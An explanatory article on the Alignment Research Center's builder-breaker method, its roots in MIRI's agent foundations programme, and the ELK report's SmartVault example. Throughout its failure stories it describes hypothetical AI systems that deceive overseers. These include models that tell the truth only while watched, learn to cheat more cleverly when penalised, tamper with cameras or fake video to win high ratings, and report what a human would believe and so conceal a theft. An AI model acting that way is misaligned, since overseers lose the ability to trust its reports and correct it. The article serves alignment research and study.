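# The Alignment Research Center's builder-breaker method and what it owes to MIRI

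## What are ARC and MIRI, and what did each set out to do?

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) are non-profits from Berkeley, California. Both have worked on AI alignment, the problem of building AI systems that try to do what people want. MIRI is two decades older, and in the mid-2010s it worked mainly on the mathematics of ideal reasoning. ARC, which Paul Christiano founded in 2021, looks for ways to train AI systems so that they stay trustworthy however capable they become. It tests its ideas largely on paper, in a builder-breaker game where a builder proposes a training method and a breaker describes a plausible case in which the method fails. Christiano had attended MIRI's mathematical workshops almost a decade before he started ARC.

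ARC and MIRI use "alignment" in slightly different senses. ARC speaks of intent alignment and assumes that AI is built as it is today, through machine learning. Such systems can behave as if they had goals, but their makers can hardly tell or control what those goals are. ARC wants to train these systems to be helpful and honest. At MIRI, Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, called a smarter-than-human system aligned if it "reliably pursues beneficial goals", and they meant this to cover almost any sufficiently advanced system, however it was built.

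### How engineers train a neural network

A neural network is a long calculation. It takes in numbers that represent a text or an image, multiplies and adds them in many layers, and outputs other numbers, which might represent the next word. The multipliers are the network's weights. A large model may have trillions of weights, and nobody sets them by hand.

A toy network with one weight, *w*, multiplies its input by *w*. If the input is 2 and the right answer is 6, then at *w* = 1 the network outputs 2, which is 4 too low. The loss is a number that measures how bad the answer is. A common choice is the square of the error, here (2*w* − 6)² = 16. Gradient descent computes the slope of the loss, meaning how fast the loss changes as *w* changes, and moves *w* slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. The slope here is 4(2*w* − 6) = −16, so with a step size of 0.1 the weight goes up by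 1.6, to 2.6. The answer is now 5.2 and the loss is 0.64, and a few more steps bring *w* very close to 3. Real training does this to all the weights at once, over an enormous number of examples.

Only the loss on the training examples guides this process, which is a problem because different settings can have the same loss. If the toy network has a second adjustable number, *b*, it computes *wx* + *b*. The settings *w* = 3, *b* = 0 and *w* = 0, *b* = 6 then both fit the one example perfectly, but for the input 10 the first gives 30 and the second gives 6.

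A second example would settle the matter in the toy case, but with a powerful AI system, the situations that worry people most, such as a real chance to escape supervision, are hard to stage convincingly. Christiano (2026), in *Returning to ARC*, notes that current systems already recognise when people are evaluating them. A model that always tells the truth would look the same to the developer as one that tells the truth only while it believes it is in training. Penalties for bad behaviour have the same weakness, since a model can lower its loss either by behaving well or by getting better at avoiding the penalty. Christiano thinks the evidence of the last few years has made it look more likely that models will learn to avoid the penalty. Christiano and Wiblin (2026), in *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, report that models penalised for cheating sometimes learn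 to cheat more cleverly.

Looking inside the network does not yet help much. Christiano's example is GPT-5.6, an OpenAI model. It solves randomly generated mathematics problems at a high rate, but he can only find that rate by running the model and counting its correct answers, not by working it out from the weights.

### MIRI and agent foundations

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Brian and Sabine Atkins founded MIRI in 2000, as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, to bring about smarter-than-human AI as fast as possible. By MIRI's own account, they assumed that greater intelligence entails greater morality. Yudkowsky concluded that this was completely wrong, and around 2003 the institute turned to what it called the Friendly AI problem. From about 2006 to 2012 it mostly built a community of people who cared about the risks of advanced AI. From 2013 it worked mainly on what it named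 agent foundations, the mathematics of ideal reasoning and decision, which was meant to make advanced AI understandable before anyone built it.

Soares and Fallenstein organised that programme around three challenges. Designers would have to make an agent that reliably pursues the goals they give it, state good goals formally, and ensure that the agent helps them correct it, because early versions are bound to contain mistakes. They did not think testing alone could ever justify confidence in such an agent. As one illustration, they cite an experiment in which Bird and Layzell used an evolutionary search to make an oscillator. The search found a circuit that used the tracks on the motherboard as a makeshift radio and amplified signals from nearby computers. A simulation containing only the parts that seemed relevant would never have produced this solution.

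In addition to tests, MIRI wanted an exact statement of the problem the system should solve and an explanation of why the system would solve it. The explanation had to wait for real systems, but MIRI thought the problem should be stated as early as possible, and took chess as its model. Edgar Allan Poe argued in 1836 that no mere machine could play chess, because the position on the board doesn't dictate the next move. In 1950 Claude Shannon described ideal play as a search through the tree of possible moves. No computer can build the full tree, but the idea of it lets a programmer explain why a practical shortcut should work. MIRI hoped to do for general intelligence what Shannon had done for chess.

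Some of the programme's open problems are similar to problems ARC later worked on. One is ontology identification, the problem of finding the concepts of a goal inside a machine's model of the world. For example, someone might want as much diamond as possible and define diamond as an arrangement of atoms. If the machine models the world in terms of quantum physics, they need a way to tell which part of the model represents diamond.

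A reasoner faces logical uncertainty when it has all the facts but too little time to work out what follows from them. For example, a person may know every lever of a Rube Goldberg machine and still not know which of two chutes the ball will come out of. Standard probability theory can't represent this uncertainty because it assumes that a reasoner knows all the logical consequences of any hypothesis. The agenda lists a proposal of Christiano's among the attempts to assign probabilities to logical sentences, but describes it as not yet fully satisfactory.

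Self-reference poses another problem. Gödel's second incompleteness theorem implies that a sufficiently strong, consistent formal system cannot prove its own consistency. An agent that trusts only proofs therefore has difficulty justifying trust in a successor that reasons the same way, which is a problem if AI systems are meant to build better ones.

MIRI no longer does this work in-house. According to MIRI (2024), Soares and Yudkowsky had become increasingly pessimistic that it would yield significant results in the time available, and the Agent Foundations team left to continue independently. Their doubt was about timing, and it leaves open whether the problems were the right ones. MIRI now campaigns for a stop to AI development until someone has solved the alignment problem.

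### Christiano and the founding of ARC

Christiano was at the University of California, Berkeley, when he joined Yudkowsky and two Google employees, Marcello Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász, for a workshop that MIRI (2013) later counted as its first Workshop on Logic, Probability, and Reflection. The four tried to let a system of probabilities refer to itself without paradox. MIRI's *Probabilistic Metamathematics and the Definability of Truth* (2013) credits Christiano with the idea behind the approach.

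Christiano then took a doctorate in statistical learning theory at Berkeley and, according to his short biography, ran the language model alignment team at OpenAI. There he helped invent reinforcement learning from human feedback, a technique in which people judge a model's answers and training pushes the model towards the ones they prefer. The technique helped make ChatGPT possible, but Christiano does not expect it to be enough. He told BetaKit, in *Pioneering safety researcher Paul Christiano unpacks AI’s “dangerous moment”*, that it "will probably break down at some point" as systems grow.

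When Christiano (2021) made ARC public in *Announcing the Alignment Research Center*, he was its only member. He planned to work on theory first and study the resulting techniques in practice later. By the following winter he had one research colleague, Mark Xu. ARC told applicants at the time that it wanted alignment strategies that would keep working however far developers scaled up machine learning and however the models ended up working internally. The last condition is very demanding because it rules out any method that depends on models thinking in some convenient way, even if every model so far has thought that way.

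For a while ARC had a second branch, Beth Barnes's evaluations project, ARC Evals, which tested what existing models could do. In early 2023 it examined GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude for dangerous capabilities. At the end of that year it became a separate non-profit, METR, and ARC kept the theoretical research. Christiano left for a post in the US government in 2024. He is now ARC's executive director again. He also advises the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation and sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation.

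### What "worst case" means

ARC's demand has a familiar counterpart in the study of algorithms. The simplest version of quicksort sorts a list by comparing every other item with the first and splitting them into a pile of smaller items and a pile of larger ones. It then does the same to each pile. On the list 4, 2, 1, 3, 6, 5, 7, it makes six comparisons with the 4 and then two within each pile of three, for a total of ten. The average over all 5,040 possible orders of seven items is about 13.5.

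If the list is 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, each round removes only the first item and leaves the rest in one pile. The method therefore makes 6 + 5 + 4 + 3 + 2 + 1 = 21 comparisons, the most that any list of seven items can take. The gap between the average and the worst case is much wider for a thousand items, which take roughly 11,000 comparisons on average and 499,500 at worst. A programmer who tested the method on shuffled lists would practically never see the worst case, but a user would meet it the first time they sorted a list that was already in order.

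An average-case standard judges a method by how it does on typical inputs, and so depends on what counts as typical, while a worst-case standard requires a guarantee that holds for every input. ARC replaces quicksort with a training method, and the list with the many ways a trained model might work inside. A computer scientist can survey all orders of seven numbers and prove that 21 is the limit, but nobody has a survey of all the possible minds that training might produce, so ARC works with the cases its researchers can think of. ARC says it is unsatisfied with an algorithm if it can see "any plausible story about how it eventually breaks down".

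A method that survives has only survived the stories that people have told so far. ARC also concedes that it may throw out methods that would have worked thanks to some helpful structure in realistic models. In return, it can work faster, because it can discard most ideas without writing any code. ARC has since begun to consider the average case as well, and it states a version of its current conjecture about random instances of a given kind of network.

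### From the 2012 workshop to 2026

- 11–18 November 2012: Christiano, Yudkowsky, Herreshoff and Bárász hold the first workshop.
- 30 January 2013: the Singularity Institute announces its new name, which MIRI (2013) explains by the risk of confusion with Singularity University.
- April 2013: MIRI schedules a second workshop, with eight additional participants.
- 15 October 2013: Christiano presents the work on truth and probability at Harvard.
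- 2014: Soares and Fallenstein set out the agent foundations agenda.
- 2017: MIRI shifts its main effort to more engineering-heavy research, and Christiano joins OpenAI.
- December 2020: Soares reports that the research push of 2017 has largely failed.
- 26 April 2021: Christiano announces ARC.
- 14 December 2021: ARC publishes its first technical report, on eliciting latent knowledge, by the dating of LessWrong's *Alignment Research Center (ARC)*.
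- 9 March 2022: ARC announces the results of a prize for proposals on that problem.
- November 2022: ARC presents its paper on heuristic arguments, *Formalizing the presumption of independence*.
- 2023: MIRI makes policy and communications a higher priority than research.
- 4 December 2023: ARC Evals becomes METR.
- 16 April 2024: Christiano's appointment as head of AI safety at the US AI Safety Institute becomes public, as Akin Gump's *Commerce Department Announces New Leadership of US AI Safety Institute* (2024) records.
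- End of June 2024: the Agent Foundations team leaves MIRI.
- 2025: ARC reorganises its research around outperforming random sampling, a change that Neyman (2025), in *Competing with sampling*, credits with most of that year's progress.
- 4 August 2026: Christiano announces his return to ARC.
- 9–11 November 2026: Christiano gives the Hinton Lectures in Toronto on the risk of an AI takeover.

Christiano attended the first workshop, so he knew MIRI's problems at first hand. But ARC's way of working may not have come from there, since he spent the years in between training language models and studying learning theory. The remaining questions are what exactly ARC's method is and how much of it came from MIRI.

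## How does the builder-breaker game work, and why must a method survive every case?

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) sets out the rules of ARC's game between a builder and a breaker. It applies the game to the problem of eliciting latent knowledge (ELK), which is to get a model to report what it knows even when people cannot check the answer. One person can play both roles, as Christiano was already doing in his own research. In a post about his methodology earlier in 2021, he described alternating between inventing an algorithm and inventing a story in which it fails.

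### A round, step by step

ARC's own example is an AI system that guards a diamond, but a more ordinary one is enough to show how the game works. Suppose an AI system moves money between thousands of a company's accounts, and the owners want to be able to ask it whether any money has gone missing.

1. The builder proposes a training strategy. In this case, auditors answer the question for small groups of accounts, which they can check completely, and the developers train the model to give the same answers. The builder hopes that it will keep answering honestly when there are too many accounts for anyone to check.
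2. The breaker proposes a test case, a description of how the model and the people reason. Perhaps the model keeps an exact internal ledger of where every dollar is, and the auditors go by the monthly statements.
3. The builder describes what the model should ideally learn in that test case. It should look up the answer in its ledger.
4. The breaker describes something bad that the model could learn instead. It could work out what an auditor would conclude from the statements and give that as its answer.
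5. The builder can try to show that this scenario is implausible. That may mean asking for more details until some of them conflict, or arguing that training would produce the good behaviour after all.

On the small groups of accounts, the auditors are always right, so both behaviours give the same answers and have the same loss. They differ only when someone has moved money but the statements still look normal. In that case, a model that answers from the ledger reports the theft, while a model that imitates an auditor reports that nothing is wrong.

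The builder might object that imitating an auditor takes more calculation than reading a ledger, so gradient descent would find the honest behaviour first. The breaker then has to make the case more specific. If the ledger has millions of entries in a format no auditor would recognise, and the auditors follow a one-page checklist, imitating them could easily be simpler to learn.

If the builder shows that the scenario is implausible, the strategy survives and the breaker has to find another counterexample. Otherwise, the builder has to find another strategy. The breaker never has to show that the scenario is likely.

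A new strategy also has to handle the old counterexamples. One commenter on Christiano's post pointed out that computer scientists automate this kind of search when they want something that works in every case. For example, a program might look for a number divisible by every whole number from 2 to 6. It guesses 1, and 2 is a counterexample. The smallest number divisible by 2 is 2, which fails for 3. The smallest number divisible by both 2 and 3 is 6, which fails for 4. The next guess, 12, fails for 5, and the one after that, 60, passes every test. Each guess has to satisfy only the counterexamples found so far, which is much easier than considering every case at once. The program can stop at 60 because it can check all five divisors, whereas ARC's game stops when nobody can think of another counterexample.

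ARC hopes the game will end in one of two ways. The builder may find a strategy that seems to work on paper, which researchers can then start testing in practice. Or the breaker may find a test case that defeats every strategy anyone can think of and makes people doubt whether the problem has a solution. ARC would count this as success too, because it would show exactly where the difficulty lies. Nancy Lynch, a theorist of distributed computing, gave similar advice about proving a task impossible. She and her colleagues often worked on the proof until they got stuck, then looked for a method that would do the task, and then returned to the proof, because a task that looks impossible may have a solution.

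### What the breaker has to show

To win at ELK, the breaker has to argue that the model understood the question, gave an unambiguously wrong answer, and had the knowledge to answer correctly.

In the accounts example, the model understands the question if it can predict what auditors would say about almost any made-up set of accounts, because it then knows how they use the word "missing". Money in a thief's account is clearly missing, but whether a payment that will arrive tomorrow is missing depends on the definition, so the breaker cannot win with that case. The best evidence that a model knows better is that it correctly predicts the consequences of an event while reporting that the event did not happen. If a model forecasts the exact day the pension fund will run out of money but still reports that none is missing, it almost certainly knows about the theft.

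Christiano and colleagues call this the narrow version of ELK, which leaves out borderline cases and deeply confusing situations. They think a strategy whose only failures were debatable would already be very promising.

Most moves in a real game are vaguer than this. The builder usually starts with a broad idea that could lead to many strategies, such as training only on answers the auditors are sure of. The breaker tries to defeat all of them at once, and the builder adds details only if the breaker is having trouble. Either player may leave a step vague, as long as it could be made precise. ARC compares this to a mathematician who leaves part of a proof informal because they expect they could write it out in full. If the players could not make a vague counterexample precise, they would take that as a sign that they had trusted their intuitions too far.

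Christiano admits that traditional theorists have an advantage. Someone who studies networks of points and lines might also start with a vague hard case, such as two dense clusters with only two lines between them. But if anyone doubts the case, the theorist can list every point and line, whereas nobody can list everything about a possible world. Christiano thinks this is usually a difference of degree, since theorists very rarely write out the whole network and he can make most of his stories exact in the parts that matter. The difference still matters when two players disagree, because the theorist can settle the question by running the algorithm on the network, while the breaker can only add details to the story.

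### Three methods and how they fail

The three training methods in Christiano's post show how the game proceeds. He wanted to rule out what he called egregious misalignment, in which an AI system strategically deceives people and resists their attempts to correct it.

He began with human feedback. An AI system watches the world through cameras and takes actions, and part of it learns to predict what the cameras will show after any given action. People rate the predicted videos, and the developers train another part to predict the ratings. The system then searches for plans whose videos would get high ratings.

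In the failure story, the system understands the world better than the people who rate the videos. Its predictive model would predict that some plans gain it influence in ways the raters can't see. The system could use that influence to tamper with the cameras, and a faked scene can look better than anything it could really achieve. A search for highly rated videos would therefore favour plans that fake the scene.

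One commenter retold the story with goblins. They want a robot to assemble furniture, and they give it points for every finished piece they see on video. The goblins lose track of anything out of sight for a few minutes, and the robot learns to turn off its cameras while it drags in furniture from the office next door. The goblins conclude that it can create furniture by magic, and they find this very useful because the office next door keeps losing furniture.

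Christiano thought it pretty likely that something like this would happen eventually, but far from certain. The game required only that the story not contradict anything he knew about the world.

In iterated amplification, people train AI assistants to help the raters notice consequences of a plan that they might have missed, and then use those assistants to train better ones. This fails if the best way to predict the world is a model that only an enormous search can find. The search may be far more complex than anything the trained system can do when it runs, with too many intermediate results to store in its weights, so nobody could divide it into pieces small enough for the assistants. For example, a system might learn a language by processing a huge amount of text, and then seek power whenever it works in that language. People and their assistants, who never processed the text that way,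 might not be able to tell.

Another commenter, Ofer, found a failure that could affect any method that relies on helper models. A helper must be capable enough to be useful, but weak enough that people can be sure it is safe without using other helpers. There may be no such model. Ofer compared this with evolution. The first mammal was weak enough to be safe but would have been useless as a research assistant, while humans might be useful but are not reliably safe. No animal in between seems to have been both useful and safe.

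Ordinary training looks for any model that predicts well, even one that people can't understand. The third method, imitative generalization, considers only models that people can understand, perhaps with the help of assistants, and chooses the one that lets them make the best predictions. Such a model is a bit like a very thick notebook of facts about the world. If people can use it to predict what a camera will show, they should also be able to use it to work out whether a plan will hurt anyone.

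The breaker answers that the best notebook for predicting videos might contain the laws of physics, the position of every particle, and a short rule that turns those positions into pixels. Readers could follow every line and predict the video perfectly. But the notebook contains nothing about people, doors or money, so the readers still could not tell whether the plan had hurt anyone.

The story is inconsistent in this form. No computer could simulate every particle in a room, so a system that does predict videos must take shortcuts. An obvious one is to treat a door as a single object that swings on its hinges, without tracking its atoms. A notebook full of such shortcuts would contain the concepts people need, which supports the builder's case.

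The breaker can repair the story by choosing different shortcuts, and imitative generalization then fails as well. Suppose the system has learned a process of deduction, with a formal language for statements about particles and an order in which it tries inferences. Training has adjusted that order until the system quickly reaches accurate statements about pixels. The intermediate statements are useful for prediction, but they need not match anything that people have a word for. Christiano thinks it may be possible to specify such a process completely, including the language and the order of the search, and to show why it leads to misalignment in a toy scenario.

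A commenter still doubted that the physics story led to egregious misalignment, because people would surely notice that they could learn nothing from their notebook about what they cared about, and would look for a better one. They probably would notice, but they may not be able to find a better one with the same effort. Christiano and colleagues describe the same difficulty in the ELK report. The model that predicts best may use no familiar concepts, and it is then unclear how people could use it to answer questions about anything except the video. They could insist on a model that is easier to understand, but it might predict worse or be far harder to find. ARC counts either outcome as a defeat for the builder.

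### Why a safe method must also be competitive

ARC compares every proposal with an unaligned benchmark, the ordinary way of training an equally capable model. Christiano's standard example is the human feedback method with the cameras. A safe method should perform as well as the benchmark and need only a little more computation for training.

The main reason for this rule is that developers have strong incentives to build whatever works best. If the safe version of a system costs ten times as much as the dangerous one, someone may well deploy the dangerous one, even if others try hard to stop them.

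The rule also keeps the game from being too easy. Without a limit on resources, the builder of the accounting system could propose to hire a million auditors, or have scientists study each transfer for a year before it goes through. With the limit, the breaker can also win by showing that the honest version of a system would take far more computation than the benchmark.

The rule is pessimistic, since governments or companies might agree to use a slower, safer method. But someone can accept it for research purposes without believing that such agreements are impossible. A safe method would need an agreement if it were expensive, but not if it were cheap.

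The players can also change the rules by adding an assumption about the world. Christiano does this when every algorithm he can think of seems doomed, then throws out the failure stories that violate the assumption. One of his examples is the strategy-stealing assumption, which is roughly that people with equally capable aligned AI could do anything an unaligned AI could do to gain influence over the future.

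One commenter thought that alignment researchers were much too reluctant to add assumptions. He had designed an agent with built-in safety interlocks, and he asked whether the method let him assume that the agent was very unlikely to wrongly predict that removing the interlocks would leave it unchanged and let it produce more paperclips than any other plan. It is hard to see how the method could allow this. The strategy-stealing assumption is about the balance of power between AI systems and doesn't restrict what kind of model training will produce. His assumption is about the model itself, and the worst-case standard exists so that ARC doesn't have to rely on such assumptions.

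### Reasons for the worst-case standard

ARC sets this standard mainly because researchers may not have much time to replace a method that fails. An alignment method that works on AI systems about as capable as people might stop working soon after the systems become more capable. For example, a method that depends on people detecting a model's deception would fail once the model became better at deceiving them than they were at detecting it. Researchers might have few clear warnings that this was about to happen. They would not need a warning if their method worked however capable the model became.

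Christiano also gives practical reasons. One is that working on paper is fast. Another is that researchers can spend much of their time on simple or extreme toy cases, because an algorithm that must work everywhere must work in those too. They also do not need to know what future AI will look like or how fast it will arrive, since they have considered a very wide range of possibilities from the start.

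A commenter doubted the first two of these advantages, arguing that thinking of stories one at a time does not show that an algorithm will survive every plausible story, and that a solution to a toy problem may not work on a real one. Christiano replied that the advantages apply mostly early in the search. Researchers can work quickly until they have an algorithm that is hard to break and handles all the toy cases, which he thought was a long way off. He suspected that such an algorithm would have the right basic shape, but said it was an open question how close it would be to one that worked.

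Whether a very improbable failure should count depends on whether something is looking for it. Suppose that a misaligned AI proposes actions and ten clever people check them for hidden dangers. The AI can search for the one dangerous action that all ten will miss, so it doesn't help much that most of the other actions are harmless. Gradient descent, by contrast, doesn't search for deceptive models. If only one in a million of the models it might plausibly find is deceptive, then the chance of getting a deceptive one is about one in a million. A developer might reasonably accept that risk, but the method would still fail in ARC's game.

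The worst-case standard makes more sense as a way to solve problems than as a guide to how dangerous a particular method is. Cryptographers assume that someone is reading every message, although usually nobody is, because a code that is secure under that assumption is also secure in easier conditions. In alignment, nobody knows how to work out whether the share of deceptive models is one in a million or one in two. A method that works in both cases, if one exists, would not depend on the answer.

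A method that survives every case may not exist. Familiar results in machine learning give some reason for doubt, since no learner can guarantee good predictions in every possible world. If an opponent knows exactly how someone will guess, they can always choose the other answer. But some goals are achievable even against such an opponent. Suppose a forecaster with ten advisers must answer 1,000 yes-or-no questions. By choosing at random between the advisers, and gradually favouring those who have done well, the forecaster can guarantee making, on average, at most about 34 more mistakes than the best adviser, whatever the answers turn out to be. The forecaster may still do terribly if all ten advisers are terrible, because the guarantee is only relative to the best of them. Avoiding egregious misalignment could be a modest goal of this kind, because it does not require a model to be right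 about everything, but nobody has proved that it is.

Christiano's optimism rests on an intuition that if code he had written were searching for ingenious ways to kill him, he would feel he had made an avoidable mistake, much as if he had written wildly insecure software. He does not feel this way about every kind of failure. For example, he would see no reason to expect that a bridge could be designed to stand up even in the worst case. Other commenters, including Yudkowsky, thought misalignment was the normal result of building a powerful AI, and did not see why it should be easier to rule out than any other failure.

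In 2021 Christiano estimated a 25–50% chance of finding an alignment strategy that looks as if it works, meaning that nobody can come up with a plausible story in which it ends in egregious misalignment. He considered those odds high enough to justify trying, partly because he expected to learn something even from a failed search, which would probably turn up some simple situations in which egregious misalignment seemed inevitable.

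### Are the imagined models too simple?

The model with the ledger is far simpler than any real one, and ARC's test cases have the same weakness. In the ELK report, the model and the people both reason with Bayes nets, which are diagrams with arrows showing which facts depend on which, plus rules for calculating the facts' probabilities. A real model uses a messy mix of shortcuts, correlations and methods that nobody has identified.

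Christiano and colleagues agree that no real model will reason only with a Bayes net. But they think Bayes nets are a plausible way to reason about at least some things some of the time, and that a realistic model would probably use something similar among its other methods. A training strategy would therefore have to deal with the difficulties of this simple case as well as many others. They also see no reason why using a Bayes net should force a model to lie, and they can describe what an honest one would do, so it would be strange if a strategy failed on this simple model but worked on more complicated ones.

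That last argument is weaker than the others, since a strategy might work on real models because of some feature that a Bayes net lacks. The researchers seem to accept the risk of rejecting such a strategy because they do not expect the messiness of real models to help, and think it would probably make honesty harder to train. The only evidence they give is that they tried several other simple test cases and found similar counterexamples in all of them. They plan to consider messier systems and run experiments once a strategy survives the simple cases.

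### What does "plausible" mean?

One commenter on Christiano's post asked what it takes for a failure story to be plausible, and suggested a scale of five standards that a researcher might apply to an alignment method:

- Naive alignment: someone can tell a story about how the method works.
- Typical-case alignment: people have tried hard to think of failures, and failure does not seem to be the most likely outcome.
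- Worst-case alignment: people have tried hard and cannot think of a plausible failure.
- Ordinary paranoia: they cannot think of any failure that is logically and physically possible.
- Security mindset: in addition, they can write down an argument that the method will not fail, using only concrete premises that are very likely to be true.

The commenter thought that Christiano was using the worst-case standard, but said this depends on what counts as plausible. Worst-case alignment turns into ordinary paranoia if the definition of "plausible" is loose enough, and into typical-case alignment if it is strict enough.

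Christiano did not see much difference between worst-case alignment and ordinary paranoia. He thought of plausibility as a spectrum and saw no need to set a cutoff. As the work goes on, the most plausible remaining failure should become less and less plausible, until it is obviously absurd. Security mindset seemed to him to mean continuing the same process for longer before stopping. A researcher who had searched for a while without finding a failure story could ask why there seem to be none and try to turn the reasons into an argument. Christiano expected experiments to make up a growing share of the work by then.

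The reply works well enough while every proposal has an obvious flaw, because nobody needs an exact standard to reject a method that clearly fails. The difficulty would come when only far-fetched stories are left and someone has to decide whether to go on. The ELK report leans towards paranoia. It defends the Bayes net test case on the grounds that the case "isn't logically inconsistent or physically impossible", which is very close to the commenter's description of ordinary paranoia.

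### When is a failure story good enough?

Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher who summarised the post for his Alignment Newsletter, liked the method but didn't think he could use it himself. He wanted to know how Christiano decides that a story is convincing enough to give up on an algorithm. Since about 2016, people had been objecting that iterated amplification would struggle to translate between two languages with help from people who each knew only one of them. Shah thought this was essentially the same objection that Christiano later took seriously, and he asked what had changed.

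Christiano answered that he treats a story as plausible until someone shows that it isn't. He thought iterated amplification had always had failure stories, but as late as mid-2017 he had thought something like it might work without too many big changes. He also saw no clear line between making big changes to an algorithm and inventing a new one. This only partly answers the question about 2016. Christiano had a failure story for years and kept working on the same family of methods, presumably because he thought he could fix the problem.

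Shah then proposed a failure story that fits any method. Someone trains a model and fails to think of some circumstance. The model learns a rule of thumb that works in every circumstance they did think of, but not in this one. When the circumstance arises, the model does something terrible. No method can rule this out, since nobody can think of everything. If the story counts, the breaker wins every round and the game is pointless.

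Christiano said he usually starts by describing a model that behaves well in training and plausibly kills people outside it. He then tries to work out which rule of thumb the model has learned, and why that rule would lead it to kill people in this situation. Next he tries to refute his own story, for example by finding a different model that does even better in training, or that gradient descent would learn more easily. If the details contradict each other, he goes back. If the story still makes sense after he has tested it several times, he accepts it, since he could never fill in a billion parameters one by one.

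This deals with Shah's all-purpose story, which never names a rule of thumb. But deciding when to stop pushing is still a matter of judgement, as Shah and Christiano agreed. Shah said he did not share Christiano's intuitions well enough to make that decision, though he saw this as a fact about himself and not a criticism of the method. The need for judgement still limits how far other people can rely on the results. Anyone can check a precise counterexample, but when an experienced player reports looking for a failure story and finding none, others have to trust that he knew where to look.

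### What about the record of cryptography?

Christiano used cryptography to argue that a field can begin with informal stories. Early cryptographers started with stories about how someone might learn something about a secret, and gradually turned them into exact definitions of security. Wei Dai, a computer engineer known for his work in cryptography, said the comparison had made him much more pessimistic about alignment, and asked why it had not had the same effect on Christiano.

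Dai was worried about security proofs. Such a proof typically shows that anyone who breaks a system in a certain way could also solve a mathematical problem that experts believe is very hard. It covers only the attacks that its definitions allow for, so an attacker can still try something they leave out, such as working out the secret key from how long a computer takes over each calculation. Cryptographers have published proofs for systems that other people later broke. If that can happen in a field with exact definitions and decades of practice, alignment researchers have reason to worry about stories that they cannot state exactly.

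Christiano thought that most of these failures would not have surprised a theorist who was looking for them. In his experience, it is usually easy to describe a hypothetical attack that a security proof does not cover, and people leave such gaps open because they do not care enough about security to close them. He strongly expected that someone had described possible attacks on these systems before anyone built them, at least if theorists had examined the systems formally. He allowed that he might become more pessimistic if he went through concrete cases and found that the mistakes were subtle.

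He also doubted that alignment is much like security. Someone who defends a computer system faces attackers who already exist, while alignment is more about not creating an adversary. He was not sure how much difference this would make.

Dai also asked what else Christiano would want before anyone let a system built with such an algorithm become very powerful. Christiano would want more than an algorithm that survives the game. Wherever a failure could be catastrophic, he would want proofs of whatever people can prove, and demonstrations of how the system could fail if a key claim were wrong. He would also want researchers to make the training conditions as bad as they could without breaking the safety argument's assumptions, then test the resulting model extensively.

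## What happened when ARC played the game on eliciting latent knowledge?

ARC's best-known game is about a diamond in a vault. In the ELK report, Christiano and colleagues describe the SmartVault, a building full of sensors and machinery that can stop very sophisticated robberies. The machinery is too complicated for a person to operate, so an AI system runs it, and the owner can see the diamond through a camera.

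### The vault and its two reporters

The system works like Christiano's earlier example of human feedback. Its predictor forecasts what the camera will show after each possible sequence of actions, and the system searches for a sequence whose predicted video people would rate highly. Many sequences are too complicated for people to follow, so they can judge them only by the video. A sequence that swaps the diamond for a convincing fake therefore gets the same rating as one that keeps it safe.

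The search may even become more likely to find a way to fake the video than a way to do the real job. One comment on ARC's announcement, *ARC's first technical report* (2021), pointed out that as people give the system more ambitious tasks, the real job gets harder while faking the video stays about equally hard.

ARC thinks it would be sensible for the owner to install more cameras. But these would have to protect the diamond from the security system itself, and a clever enough plan by that system might fool all of them.

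ARC would rather use the information already in the predictor. If a robber has put a picture of the diamond in front of the camera and the predictor correctly forecasts what the camera will show, its calculations must include the picture somewhere. ARC therefore adds a reporter, a part of the network that reads those calculations and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still in the room?" The developers train the reporter on easy cases, where a weak AI runs the vault and anyone can see what happened. They hope it will also answer honestly in hard cases.

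Training could produce at least two very different reporters. The direct translator answers from the predictor's internal model of the world. That model might track what is at every point in space, while people think of the diamond as being in the vault, in a robber's bag or out of the country. The direct translator finds the points where the diamond is and checks which of these descriptions fits. The human simulator uses only the video and the actions to work out what a person who saw them would believe.

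| What happens | Label in training | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody enters the vault | In the room | In the room | In the room |
| A robber carries the diamond out in full view | Gone | Gone | Gone |
| A robber hides the theft behind a picture of the diamond | None, because people can't tell | Gone | In the room |

Both reporters match every label, so they have the same loss, and nobody can predict which one gradient descent would find. If people sometimes label a case wrongly, training even favours the human simulator, because it makes the same mistakes. ARC mostly assumes the labels are perfect, which makes the builder's job easier.

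This is enough for the breaker to win the round. The model can predict how people use the words "diamond" and "room", the diamond is plainly gone, and the model could not have predicted the video without taking the picture into account. People don't need to be able to understand how the robbery worked. Ajeya Cotra, who co-wrote the report, explained in the comments that a robber might use technology beyond human comprehension, and the reporter should still say that the diamond is gone.

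### Better training data

The two reporters would get different scores if the training data included cases that fool an observer but are still labeled correctly. The builder could get such cases by putting a trusted person at the controls and asking them to deceive the people watching. Suppose the camera has a hundred software flaws that a person could think of. The operator thinks of flaws 7, 9 and 42, and uses flaw 9. An observer checks for flaws 12, 17 and 90, finds nothing wrong and concludes that the diamond is safe. Since the label comes from the operator, a reporter that simulates the observer gets this case wrong.

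The breaker answers that the reporter could simulate a much more thorough observer, who checks for all hundred flaws. This reporter would detect any trick a human operator could invent, so it would score as well as the direct translator. But it would miss an attack based on physics that people don't know, such as a way to corrupt the camera's memory through an obscure property of its transistors.

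The next strategy is to teach people more physics. AI assistants could propose hypotheses, run experiments and explain the results, and the operator could then stage attacks that no unaided person would understand. Christiano and colleagues assume for the sake of argument that the assistants are honest and do this as well as they can. The strategy still fails if it costs too much. For example, training a more powerful version of AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins, might be much cheaper than training a system that can also explain why a protein folds as it does.

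If ARC's limit on computation rules out teaching people every fact the predictor uses, some of those facts will remain unknown to them. A reporter could then simulate the best-informed person the limit allows. It would answer every training question correctly but miss any tampering that depends on the unknown facts.

Imitative generalization might make all this science unnecessary, because people would adopt the model of the world that best predicts the video. The builder hopes that they would learn about transistors and still know what a diamond is. The breaker answers, as in Christiano's earlier post, that the best model may contain no familiar concepts, a problem ARC calls an ontology mismatch. People then could not use the model to label the video.

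Christiano and colleagues did not think this left the builder completely stuck. They imagined that aliens were simulating our universe and handed us the program. It might have taken people tens of thousands of years to work out its rules, but if they could watch it run, they might find themselves in it within a few years. The right match between the program and everyday life might be obvious once they found it. But the researchers wanted a procedure for recognising the right match in any model, and they didn't have one.

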